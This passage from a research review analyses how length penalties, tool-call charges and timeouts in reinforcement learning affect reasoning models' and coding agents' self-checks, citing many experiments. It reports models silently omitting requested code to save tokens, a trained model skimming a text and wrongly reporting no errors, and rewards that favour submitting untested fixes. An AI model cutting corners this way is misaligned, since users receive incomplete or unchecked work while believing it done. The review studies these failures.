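None of these coefficients shows that checking causes right answers. The strongest negative result could be due to hard problems, because a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem tends to guess and test its guesses, and also tends to get the problem wrong. Longer traces went with wrong answers too (−0.36), probably for the same reason. The positive results could reflect reverse causation, because a model has something definite to check only once it has reached a plausible answer.

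Verification could also predict correctness because the stronger of the five models happen to verify more, even if no check ever changes an answer. The regression had 75 features for only 500 traces, and many of those features overlap. Lasso may keep one feature and drop another that carries nearly the same information, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

A causal test has to change the checks without changing the rest of the model. Long and colleagues came closer to this by suppressing rechecks while the model was writing. Average accuracy fell slightly, a result that doesn't rely on comparing easy problems with hard ones.

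### Counting backtracks

A cruder way to track self-correction is to count backtracks, the points where a model turns back from what it has just written. Arora and Zanette report that their length training cut the average number of backtracks per MATH500 answer from 19.14 to 6.39, or 67%. Backtracks only partly overlap with checks, because a check that confirms a result involves no backtracking, and a model can backtrack because a method is slow rather than because it has found an error.

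Shorter answers would contain fewer backtracks even if the model backtracked at the same rate, so the fall in backtracks has to be compared with the fall in length. The strongest penalty shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 answers by about 57%. Backtracks fell by 67%, which suggests that they also became somewhat less frequent per token. The reward could produce this without measuring backtracks if longer correct answers to a question contain more backtracks per token than shorter ones.

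Counting words such as "wait" can miss a drop in self-checking. ThinkARM classifies a bare "wait" or "hmm" as Monitor, which made up 1.8% of all tokens in the original model and between 1.6% and 1.8% in the three length-trained models. Verify's share fell from 11.4% to as little as 7.0%. L1's output contained about as much hesitation per token as the original model's, but much less verification.

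Even a rate per token can mislead, because it mixes long answers with short ones. Suppose a model backtracks 5 times per 1,000 tokens in 5,000-token answers and twice per 1,000 tokens in 1,000-token answers, and nine of its ten answers are long. Its overall rate is 4.9. After length training, nine of the ten are short, and the rates have risen to 6 in the long answers and 3 in the short ones. The overall rate has fallen to 4.1, even though the model backtracks more often at each length. A fair test therefore uses the same questions before and after training and compares answers of similar length.

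Reinforcement learning can leave backtracking almost unchanged when trace length stays the same. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares a model before and after training, using 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems. With reinforcement learning, the average trace went from 7,148 tokens to 7,136, and backtracks per trace went from 24.2 to 23.9. This makes it more likely that the length penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the fall that Arora and Zanette measured. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, cut backtracks to 14.4 per trace, so training can reduce backtracking without a length penalty.

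The overall averages in the physics experiment don't show that backtracks increased in correct attempts and decreased in wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, the average rose from 12.9 to 20.6 backtracks per correct attempt and fell from 31.4 to 27.7 per wrong attempt. The paper suggests that the model learned to put more work, including useful self-correction, into problems it could solve. But correct attempts also grew from 3,594 tokens to 5,399, so their backtracks per 1,000 tokens rose only from 3.6 to 3.8. The trained model may also have started solving harder problems, which take longer and involve more false starts. In that case, the average for correct attempts would rise even if the model handled each problem as before.

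## What goes wrong after length training, and what does not?

Researchers usually test length training on the kind of problem used in training, mostly mathematics with short answers. A model can keep its score on those problems and still do worse on work that needs a long, careful procedure. Skipping a check is only one possible cause. The model may also have too little room to work out the answer, it may leave out part of what the user asked for, or the training may have become unstable.

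### Looking for one misspelled word

In early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,400 mathematics problems. They used Arora and Zanette's method, which penalizes length only in correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up during training, but each saved version of the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once, so the researchers could have missed a drop of several points.

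They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model recited the text word by word and got the count right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the failures, the model's reasoning began with a plan to assess whole paragraphs at once, and the model reported no errors.

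Each percentage comes from 100 attempts, and the researchers estimate the difference at about 2.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. But the estimate covers only the variation between attempts at this one text, and a text with other mistakes might give a different result. The baseline was also the model before any reinforcement learning, so the length penalty may not explain all of the drop.

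The shortcut accounts for most of the extra failures. There were 6 failures before training and 16 after, and about 8 of the 16 came from judging whole paragraphs. When the prompt told the trained model to think step by step, it went back to reading word by word, so it could still carry out the careful procedure but no longer did so by default.

The experiment is better evidence about checking than a fall in a benchmark score, because the researchers could see which procedure the model dropped and could bring it back. It shows that a preference for short procedures can carry over from mathematics to a task that never appeared in training, but it isn't direct evidence about self-checks, since the model was checking somebody else's text. The remedy is easy only for a user who suspects a problem, and a user who is told that a text has no errors has little reason to ask again.

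Cutting reasoning short at inference time can have a related effect. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) reports that two methods of doing this made the answers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B less consistent. The paper suggests that models with little time to reason may fall back on shallow patterns, such as always choosing option A.

### Code the model did not copy

The same two researchers also tested the model on refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. In each task, the model was given a class (related functions, called methods, grouped together) and had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it, and return the full working result. They compared the original model, a version trained for 100 steps without a length penalty, and their most compressed version, which was trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and then 60 more at α = 0.6. Each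 version made 50 attempts per task.

On two of the tasks, the compressed model's accuracy dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but it often stopped just before the place where the old method had been and left out the rest. None of the missing methods used the function that had moved, so the model only had to copy them unchanged.

The researchers then reordered the methods so that a later one did need an edit, and accuracy recovered fully. The model evidently distinguished the code that mattered to the change from the rest, which it left out. A language model given the reasoning traces couldn't detect the omission, because the traces didn't mention it.

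The researchers consider this a mild form of laziness, since the model made all the critical edits. That judgment is generous, because the user had asked for the complete code, and a program that calls one of the missing methods would fail. But the omission is weak evidence that training removed a self-check. The penalty counted answer tokens as well as reasoning tokens, so leaving out code directly saves tokens. Training on mathematics problems would not have revealed this habit, because the final answer is a number or a short expression, with almost nothing to cut. A developer could test this explanation by penalizing only the reasoning tokens.

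This damage did not appear in ordinary conversation. The researchers took 100 single-turn requests from WildBench, a collection of real chat data, and had a language model compare the answers of versions trained with and without the penalty. The two versions were very similar in confident false statements, confusion, hostile tone and amount of information. But with only 100 requests, the comparison could easily miss a rise in false statements from 5% to 10%, and the judging model saw only the answers, not the reasoning.

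### Accuracy at different trained lengths

These experiments compare one or two penalty strengths. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small open models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the type and strength of the length control. They plotted accuracy against average response length on four sets of mathematics problems and, for one model, on programming problems too.

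In many of these settings, accuracy was highest at an intermediate response length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one.

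The drop at long lengths remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit to 64,000 tokens in tests of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so running out of room wasn't the only cause. To explain the drop, they sampled 16 or 64 responses to each problem and recorded whether the most common answer was right. This measure kept improving with length even where the average accuracy of a single response had stopped rising or begun to fall.

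In an invented example, two models attempt the same two problems many times. The model that writes shorter responses solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and the second in 20%, and most of its attempts at the second give the same wrong answer. The model that writes longer responses solves them in 60% and 45% of attempts, and its wrong answers are scattered. Its average accuracy is lower, at 52.5% against 55%, but its most common answer is right on both problems instead of one. The longer-writing model is therefore better for a user who takes a majority vote, though worse for one who samples a single response.

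Extra checks could contribute to both effects. They would make the right answer more common by repairing errors, and would make the answers vary more between attempts by occasionally turning a right answer into a wrong one. Nohara and colleagues didn't label the steps in their traces, so they can't say how much of either effect comes from checking.

The exceptions were on AIME 2025, the hardest of their problem sets, where accuracy kept rising with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. They suggest that even the versions that wrote the most hadn't reached the length beyond which accuracy falls. A penalty tuned to the best length on easier problems would therefore be too strong for these harder ones.

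### When responses collapse

Training can also make responses too short. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, call it "length collapse" when responses shrink drastically while the reward keeps rising. They distinguish this from "training collapse", in which the reward also falls.

Their most extreme case is Llama3.1-8B, trained with a length term that follows a cosine curve. Its responses averaged 9 tokens and its accuracy on MATH500 was 10.0%, compared with 697 tokens and 28.8% when the reward depended only on correctness. On GPQA's four-option science questions, its accuracy was 25.8%, about the same as random guessing. Responses of 9 tokens contain no reasoning, so the missing checks are a small part of what the model lost.

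Qwen2.5-7B collapsed less completely under the same reward. When asked where x² ÷ (x − 3)² is at least zero, it wrote only the correct answer. A model might well solve such an easy question without writing out any steps, though Wang and colleagues regard this as rote memorization. The fall in its MATH500 accuracy from 78.2% to 63.4% is better evidence of harm. Before this training, these were conventional models that wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on average, so a reasoning model's output could shrink much more.

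Wang and colleagues prevented the collapse by having a second model score each correct solution for conciseness instead of counting its tokens. However, their scoring instructions list extra confirmation or verification as a sign of repetition, and give the lowest scores to solutions that include extra verification with tools such as Python. The instructions don't distinguish checks that find an error from checks that don't, so the scores discourage both.

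Reasoning models can collapse too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps under a range of rewards. All eight runs whose reward had a length term that varied continuously for wrong answers collapsed. Of the six runs whose reward limited the length term to right answers or used a simple threshold, one collapsed. Another run with the same reward stayed stable, and the two differed only in their random starting conditions. By the end, the stable run scored 84.4% on MATH500 with 2,255 tokens per response, and the collapsed run scored 59.6% with 591.

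The collapses are real, but their cause is not yet well established. Lee and colleagues attribute them to the pressure to shorten wrong answers. In a group where every rollout is wrong, the strength of such a penalty cancels out of the advantages, just as it does when every rollout is right. They argue that the advantages can then grow without limit, but dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below 3.9. The formula they print for one of the collapsed runs also gives wrong answers more reward as they get longer, the opposite of the pressure they describe.

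Their saved versions from five runs show how suddenly accuracy can fall. Every version that averaged more than 2,500 tokens on MATH500 scored at least 86%, close to the original model's 88.8% with 5,553 tokens. The four versions between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens scored 76 to 84%, and every version below 1,500 scored less than 70%. A developer who stopped at 2,600 tokens could reasonably conclude that half of the model's text was unnecessary, but accuracy would be much lower after a few hundred more training steps.

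### Harder problems and other subjects

Even the run that Lee and colleagues call stable lost far more accuracy than one would guess from its MATH500 score. The table compares that run with the original model and with their own method, which rewards short correct answers but reduces the pressure to be brief when accuracy falls. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Problem set | Original model | Fixed length reward, stable run | Adjustable length reward |
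|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 78.1%, 3,509 |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.3%, 9,579 | 33.2%, 4,767 | 55.3%, 5,177 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 36.7%, 8,922 |

With the fixed reward, accuracy fell by 4 points on MATH500 and by 22 on Olympiad Bench, which has 674 problems. On AIME, the number of right answers fell by only six, from nine to three. In Arora and Zanette's results, by contrast, accuracy fell most on the easiest problems, so a developer can't assume that accuracy will hold on either easy or hard problems.

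The two trained versions wrote similar amounts, but one kept its accuracy on Olympiad Bench and the other lost two fifths of it, so length alone can't explain the loss. The version with the fixed reward may have cut more useful steps, including checks, or the training may have damaged the model in some other way. A fully collapsed model that averaged 1,222 tokens scored 32.5% on the same problems, almost as much as the stable run did with four times the text, so the stable run's remaining reasoning apparently contributed very little to its accuracy.

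NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy under a hard token cap to poor optimization during reinforcement learning, an explanation that doesn't involve checks. Its recipe changes how training normalizes rewards, limits updates and selects questions. It cut output by more than 70% and exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods. If better training recovers the accuracy under the same simple cap, some of the losses in earlier experiments were avoidable. But the result doesn't show that the models kept their checks, because a model could make up for missing checks with better first attempts.

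Losses can also appear in subjects outside the training data. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), methods that trained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics also shortened its responses in science, programming, question answering and work with long documents. One of these methods generally had the highest accuracy on the mathematics and question-answering sets. However, simple training without a length penalty beat every method designed for efficiency on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and LongBench v2, which uses long documents. Both tasks reward attention to many details, so the results are consistent with a loss of checking, but the comparison doesn't show which steps were missing.

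### Questions that have no answer

A model may also need to check the question itself, which can rest on something false or leave out information needed to answer it. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FaithEval questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. It compared how often each shortened model and its original responded that the passage didn't contain the answer.

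| Original model | Method | Recognized as unanswerable | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1, exact | 51.0% → 34.6% | 1,125 → 395 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 53.2% → 36.4% | 487 → 691 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1, exact | 60.2% → 56.4% | 373 → 362 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1, exact | 75.8% → 79.0% | 523 → 373 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 67.4% → 73.0% | 497 → 383 |

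In the first row, the model wrote about a third as much and accepted many more unanswerable questions, so it may have lost a check when its reasoning was shortened. The second row is evidence against that explanation, because Thinkless, which trains a model to decide when to think at length, caused a similar drop in performance while the traces on these questions became longer. The two smallest models lost the most and the two largest improved. Larger models may need less text to notice that a question can't be answered, but this is only a guess based on five models and three methods.

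On Qwen3-8B, the L1 training that improved these answers also cut the share of 400 harmful requests that received a safe response from 68.8% to 58.8%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training may have overwritten what the model had learned about refusing, or that shorter reasoning leaves less room to consider harm. They didn't test either idea. The same training slightly improved the model's results on a test in 29 languages. The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found little overall change in its compliance with 2,500 requests about fraud and deception, though its refusals became more curt.

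Long reasoning often doesn't help with a flawed question. According to *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens as usual when a question lacked necessary information, and the extra text didn't help them identify the gap. Their reasoning often identified it early, but then second-guessed that conclusion and kept going through guesses about what the user meant. Non-reasoning models gave short answers and quickly pointed out the missing information.

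In these cases the model has already made the useful check but fails to act on it. Training can address that directly. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports on models trained with questions that lacked a premise. After this training, Qwen3's average response length on hard but answerable mathematics problems fell from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and its hesitations fell by 40%. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose slightly. Shorter reasoning was a by-product of learning when to stop doubting. The result therefore supports cutting empty hesitation, but it doesn't show that a length penalty would cut the same text.

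### Facts and confidence

The evidence that longer reasoning helps with factual questions is mixed. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning helps models retrieve facts they have stored, even when the question has only one step. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more false answers as they reasoned longer. A model that doesn't know a fact can't find it by rechecking its memory, and more reasoning may only lead it to guess.

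More reasoning can also make a model overconfident. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. On these questions, the gap between o3-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew by 7 percentage points from low to high effort. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports the same tendency in small models but cautions that the evidence is limited.

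Tasks with several correct solutions gave the opposite result. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with short reasoning stayed highly confident as the tasks became harder and they found fewer of the solutions, while models with long reasoning became less confident. Looking for another solution can reveal that the first list was incomplete, whereas rechecking a wrong answer may only reinforce it.

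All of these results on facts and confidence come from comparing short and long reasoning, not from comparing models before and after length training. They support the claim that brevity can prevent some errors, particularly when the model has no new information to check against. They can't show whether a model trained to be brief lowers its stated confidence when it skips a check.

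## What do tool-call costs, step limits and timeouts do to an agent's checks?

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading each result before deciding what to do next. Its external checks include running tests, reopening a file it just edited and searching for a second source.

A length penalty barely discourages external checks, because the command that starts a set of tests may be only a dozen tokens long and the model doesn't write the output that comes back. Developers instead limit these checks by penalizing tool calls, capping the number of steps (rounds of calling a tool and reading the result), or stopping an attempt that runs past a time limit. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters that write code, answer questions or operate simulated services.

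### Checks that the reference solution lacks

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to use simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop. A larger model had already worked through each task, and its calls served as the reference solution. The reward compares the trained model's calls with the reference:

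reward = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.2 × tool names + 0.1 × argument values + 0.15 × efficiency

Validity measures whether the calls are well formed and run without errors. Coverage is the share of the reference steps that the model completed in a workable order. The tool-name term is the share of the model's calls that use a tool from the reference, and the argument term measures how well the details match. These four terms can add up to 1.3. The efficiency term can only lower the reward:

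efficiency = −0.5 × (calls over budget ÷ budget)

budget = reference calls + half that number, rounded up

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so two extra calls carry no efficiency penalty. A seventh call lowers the total reward by 0.15 × 0.5 × 1/6, or 0.0125. Abdelaziz and colleagues added this penalty because rewarding coverage alone encourages a model to make as many calls as possible, since any of them might match the reference.

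Suppose the reference solution for paying a bill looks up the payee, reads the balance, makes the transfer and saves a note. A careful model might then check that the payment went through. If it reads the balance again, it uses a tool from the reference and stays within the budget, so the check doesn't lower the reward. If it instead opens the list of recent transactions, which isn't part of the reference, only four of its five calls use reference tools. The tool-name term falls from 1 to 0.8, which lowers the reward by 0.04 even though the model is still within its budget.

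This reduction is small, but dividing advantages by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of its size, as it does with a length penalty. If 16 attempts complete every reference step perfectly and eight of them also look at the transactions, those eight get an advantage of −1 and the other eight get +1.

The check can still raise the reward overall if it reveals a missing step. Completing one of four reference steps adds 0.125 to the reward, as long as no other step depends on it. A check that lowers the reward by 0.04 therefore has to lead the model to complete a missing step about a third of the time to offset the loss.

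*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) uses a stricter rule that penalizes even the first extra call. If a model makes more calls than the reference, the rule multiplies most of its reward by the number of expected calls divided by the number made. The table shows how much reward a model loses for extra calls after making four reference calls correctly. The maximum reward is 1.3 under Abdelaziz and colleagues' rule and 1 under Paprunia and colleagues' rule.

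| Extra calls | Abdelaziz and colleagues, tool from the reference | Abdelaziz and colleagues, other tool | Paprunia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.098 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.438 |

The stricter rule made sense for Paprunia and colleagues' task. Their models wrote out all their calls at once and never saw a result, so they could use an extra call as a hedge but not as a check. The same rule would be much harder on an agent that works step by step, because it sees results and can use extra calls to check them.

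Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the value of spare calls by retraining their 4-billion-parameter model with a budget of exactly the number of reference calls. Its score on BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of calling functions over several turns, fell from 29.0 to 22.4. Without the efficiency penalty, it scored 25.0, so the strict budget was worse than no penalty. The pattern was the same on a test of customer-service tasks, but the strict budget did little harm on a third test. Abdelaziz and colleagues argue that a strict budget penalizes legitimate exploration and information gathering on complex tasks. Some of those calls may be checks, but the researchers didn't count them separately.

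About 8% of the training examples need no tools. On these, the model gets a reward of 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise, so it loses the whole reward if it makes even a single lookup to confirm that no tool can help.

### Calls that a judge finds unnecessary

A penalty can rely on another model, instead of a reference solution, to identify which calls are necessary. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Spurious Tool Use* to stop agents from choosing tools for the wrong reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually require a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. In some runs they added an irrelevant label to every factual question, such as one resembling a reference to a web index. The model learned to associate the label with searching. Its search rate on primary-school mathematics problems was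 40.1% with the web-index label and 0.9% without it.

Their remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the reward for every call that GPT-5 Nano judged unnecessary:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

The search rate fell to 0.2% with or without the label. Accuracy on the labeled problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%, so in this test the penalty removed calls that weren't helping.

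The instructions to the judge are a bigger problem for checking. They define a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without the tool, and they list "double-checking" as unnecessary. A right answer therefore earns 0.5 with one double-check and 0 with two, the same as a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls. A double-check raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points, which is impossible for a model that is already right at least half the time.

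The judge receives the question, the type of tool and the text the model sends to the tool, but not the model's draft answer or the reasoning before the call. It therefore can't determine whether there was good reason to doubt the model's result. It also judges what a competent model would need, and a 7-billion-parameter model may need more help.

The results don't show whether the penalty removed useful checks. Yang and colleagues report how often the penalized model searched the web on mathematics problems, but not how often it ran Python to confirm a calculation. Accuracy held up, but they trained each version only once, for just 30 steps.

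Other methods penalize calls mainly to save money. Yang and colleagues cite one of these, OTC, a 2025 method by Wang, Qian and colleagues that favors correct answers reached with fewer calls. A rule that only counts calls penalizes a second search equally whether it confirms a date or repeats a failed query. If an answer is correct with or without the confirming search, the version without it gets a higher reward. Yang and colleagues use a judge that does distinguish checks from other calls, but they use it to penalize the checks.

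### When a test run overruns the time limit

Poolside, a company that builds coding models, uses a reward that contains no charge for ordinary tool calls. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of two agents, with 226 billion and 33 billion parameters. A program checks each finished attempt against a list of conditions, and the first one that applies sets the reward:

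1. −0.1 if the attempt contains a malformed tool call or breaks the chat format
2. −0.1 if the agent stops before making a minimum number of tool calls
3. 0 if the agent runs out of time or steps
4. 1 if the work passes the task's own tests, and 0 if it fails

Because the time limit comes before the tests, an attempt that overruns gets 0 even if its code would have passed.

Suppose an agent has written a fix that is right 80% of the time. Running a test first would let it repair some mistakes and raise its success rate to 90%, but there is a 15% chance that the test run will exceed the time limit. If slow runs are equally likely for good and bad fixes, the expected rewards are:

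without the test: 0.80

with the test: 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

Training would therefore favor submitting the fix untested, even though testing makes the finished work more reliable. Testing earns a higher expected reward only if the chance of an overrun is below 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 11.1%. For a stronger agent whose success rate rises from 95% to 98% with testing, the limit falls to 3.1%.

A 15% risk is probably high for most coding tasks. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) timed 3,699 attempts by a coding agent. The tests that graded its work took 4.1 seconds or less in half of the attempts and under 30 seconds in 90%. But in 1% of attempts, grading took more than 15 minutes, about as long as an average attempt from start to finish. These were the grader's tests, and the agent's own may have been faster or slower. Timeouts are therefore a risk mainly in projects with slow tests and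 in attempts that have already used most of their time.

The agent could also run a narrower test instead of the full set. In the example, this might raise the success rate to 88% with a 2% risk of exceeding the time limit. The expected reward would then be 0.862, higher than for the full test run or for no test. A time limit can therefore teach an agent to choose faster checks, if the project has some and the agent can tell which are relevant.

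Time limits reduce the delays that slow attempts cause in training. When Du and colleagues ran attempts in batches to select training tasks, they found 31 delays at the ends of batches, with a median of 39 minutes and a maximum of 2 hours and 16 minutes. But a developer can stop a slow attempt without scoring it as a failure. In training, Du and colleagues excluded attempts that ran out of time or failed because of faulty infrastructure. If an attempt reached its limit on turns or tokens, they graded the work as it stood.

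Either treatment reverses the result in the example. If the update leaves out attempts that overrun, the remaining attempts with a test average 0.90, compared with 0.80 for attempts without one. If the developer instead grades the unfinished attempts, and the agent had completed its draft before starting the test, the average with a test is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 0.885. But leaving out attempts that overrun, as DAPO's overlong filtering does, removes the incentive to stay within the limit, so training doesn't favor a fast test over a slow one.

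Step limits affect checks similarly, because a test uses at least one step and repairing the code after a failed test usually takes several more. Checks also tend to come late, as they do in reasoning traces. *FrogNano* (2026), which trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, found about 41 to 42% of verification calls in the last fifth of an attempt by one count and about 24% by another, compared with the 20% expected if calls were spread evenly. An agent near its step limit can therefore improve its chance of a reward by submitting work it would otherwise have tested.

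### When the test fails

Poolside also applies a penalty of −0.05 to any step in which a tool call leads to an error. The penalty affects only the tokens the model wrote in that step. Its effect on checking depends on whether a failing test counts as an error.

Poolside's report doesn't specify whether the penalty covers a test that runs properly and finds a bug. Poolside says that the penalty applies to errors "in tool execution" and is meant to discourage long chains of malformed calls. Such a test is not a malformed call, so given that purpose it should be exempt. But test programs normally return a nonzero exit code when a test fails, as commands do when they crash. A training system that relied on exit codes alone would penalize both.

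If failing tests did count, the penalty would apply to corrective checks but not confirmatory ones. An agent whose test found a real bug would lose 0.05 on that step, even if it then repaired the bug and completed the task.

The penalty would matter most on tasks that the agent usually solves. Poolside calculates an attempt's advantage by taking its reward and subtracting the average reward of the other attempts at the same task, with longer attempts counting for more. Suppose all the attempts are equally long and 60% of the others succeed. A successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.4. If the penalty of −0.05 is simply added, the failing test still has a score of 0.35, and the update makes it more likely. If all the others succeed, the advantage is zero and the failing test has a score of −0.05, so the update discourages it even though it led to the repair. The score becomes negative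 when more than 95% of the other attempts succeed.

Poolside leaves out tasks that the agent always solved before this stage of training and samples harder tasks more often. This should make such groups rare at first, but they become more common as the agent improves.

An error penalty may discourage some useful attempts even if it doesn't count failing tests, because agents that try more things also make more errors. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the number of tool calls per attempt from 31.3 to 40.9 and the number of tool errors from 5.9 to 8.8. Phrases in which the agent corrected itself also rose from 0.63 to 1.14 per attempt. The paper attributes most of the extra errors to the larger number of calls rather than to a loss of skill.

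Poolside instead penalizes an agent for making too few tool calls. The company tuned the minimum to suppress attempts that "give up" before verifying the solution. But the rule only counts calls, so an agent can satisfy it by opening files without ever running a test. It also penalizes an agent that solves an easy task quickly, because the reward applies the minimum before the task's tests. A correct fix with too few calls earns −0.1, while a wrong fix with enough calls earns 0.

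### Hidden tests and the incentive to check

Poolside's scheme gives its largest reward for passing the task's own tests, so an agent has a reason to test its work before submitting it. Poolside builds many of its tasks from changes that programmers made to public code. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the change, but cannot see the tests that came with the change. Poolside keeps a task only if the original programmer's solution passes those tests and an empty solution fails them.

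The agent can't run the hidden tests, but it can run the project's existing tests or write its own. If these reveal a mistake that the hidden tests would also catch, fixing it can raise the reward from 0 to 1. That gain easily outweighs the smaller penalties in Poolside's scheme, unless the check makes the agent run out of time or steps. But in Abdelaziz and colleagues' scheme, most of the reward comes from matching the reference calls, so an agent gains little by confirming that its actions had the intended result.

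Some evidence from training fits this incentive. *FrogNano* analyzed 12,800 attempts and found that successful ones were 5.3 percentage points more likely to include a test, and 8.1 points more likely to include one after the agent's last edit, when it checks the version the agent submits. These differences don't show that testing caused the success, because an agent that can't find the faulty code may run out of steps and fail before it has anything to test.

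Hidden tests also encourage only the checks that make passing them more likely. Suppose an agent fixes a date calculation and then checks that the instructions for users are still accurate. If no hidden test covers the instructions, the agent uses up steps on that check and gains nothing, even though a user might have wanted it.

### Counting checks during training

None of the papers on these penalties reports how often agents checked their work before and after training with a call penalty or a reward of zero for timeouts. The claim that such rules discourage checking is therefore an inference from the rewards. The inference is strong for a rule that subtracts half a point for a double-check, and weaker for a time limit that few test runs would exceed.

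Other papers do count checks while coding agents train, and several found increases. Du and colleagues rewarded their 35-billion-parameter agent only for passing the final tests. In one set-up, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. The average attempt also grew from 47 turns to 83, so the agent had many more chances to reread. It improved much less at recovering from errors, as the success rate for attempts in which a command failed partway through rose from 63.9% to 66.8%.

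In *CodeMidas* (2026), the number of different verification commands an agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per attempt during reinforcement learning. The agent's reading and searching before its first edit grew faster, from 27.2 calls to 40.1. The count of verification commands leaves out repeats, so the increase suggests that the agent checked in more ways rather than rerunning the same test.

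Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, found the opposite. They also gave a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them. But their 9-billion-parameter agent ran fewer verification tests in the second half of training, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders to use it. This may be because the agent became more confident in its first attempt at a fix, or because many of its earlier tests found nothing. Tang and colleagues trained each version only once, so the decline could also be particular to that run.

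An agent's testing can rise or fall during training even without a call penalty, so counting tests before and after training can't show what the penalty does. A developer would have to train the same agent on the same tasks with and without the penalty, then compare how often each version tests its final edit.

The tests that Tang and colleagues' agent skipped were apparently worth running. A second model, assigned to improve the agent's tools during training, changed the tool that prepares a finished fix so that it automatically ran the related tests. The program around the agent then reported any failures before the agent submitted its work. The agent's success rate rose by 6.3% relative to the previous version. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Tang and colleagues kept only changes that did well in a limited number of trial attempts. But the change avoids the problem of deciding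 how much to penalize checks, because the tests run as part of a call that the agent has to make anyway.

They also rejected a prompt that asked the agent to compare its fix with the task's requirements and identify anything it hadn't checked. The prompt raised the success rate by 2.7%, but the share of attempts usable for training fell by 7.0%, possibly because more groups consisted entirely of successes. They later accepted a version that combined the review with a tool for displaying the agent's edits, which improved both figures.

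## Can training remove redundant checks and keep useful ones?

A plain length penalty applies to every token. A better one would penalize only text the model didn't need, but that requires a rule for identifying such text. Researchers have tried counting words such as "wait", measuring whether each part of a trace makes the right answer more likely, and penalizing whatever follows the first right answer. All these methods reportedly make responses much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy. The evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the four main methods all used mathematics problems from one collection, DeepScaleR, so their results are less independent than they may appear.

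### Charging for words such as "wait"

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, count 13 words and phrases that often begin a reflective step, including "wait", "hmm", "check", "verify", "alternatively", "but" and "however". Their method, ARLCP, adds this count to Arora and Zanette's reward:

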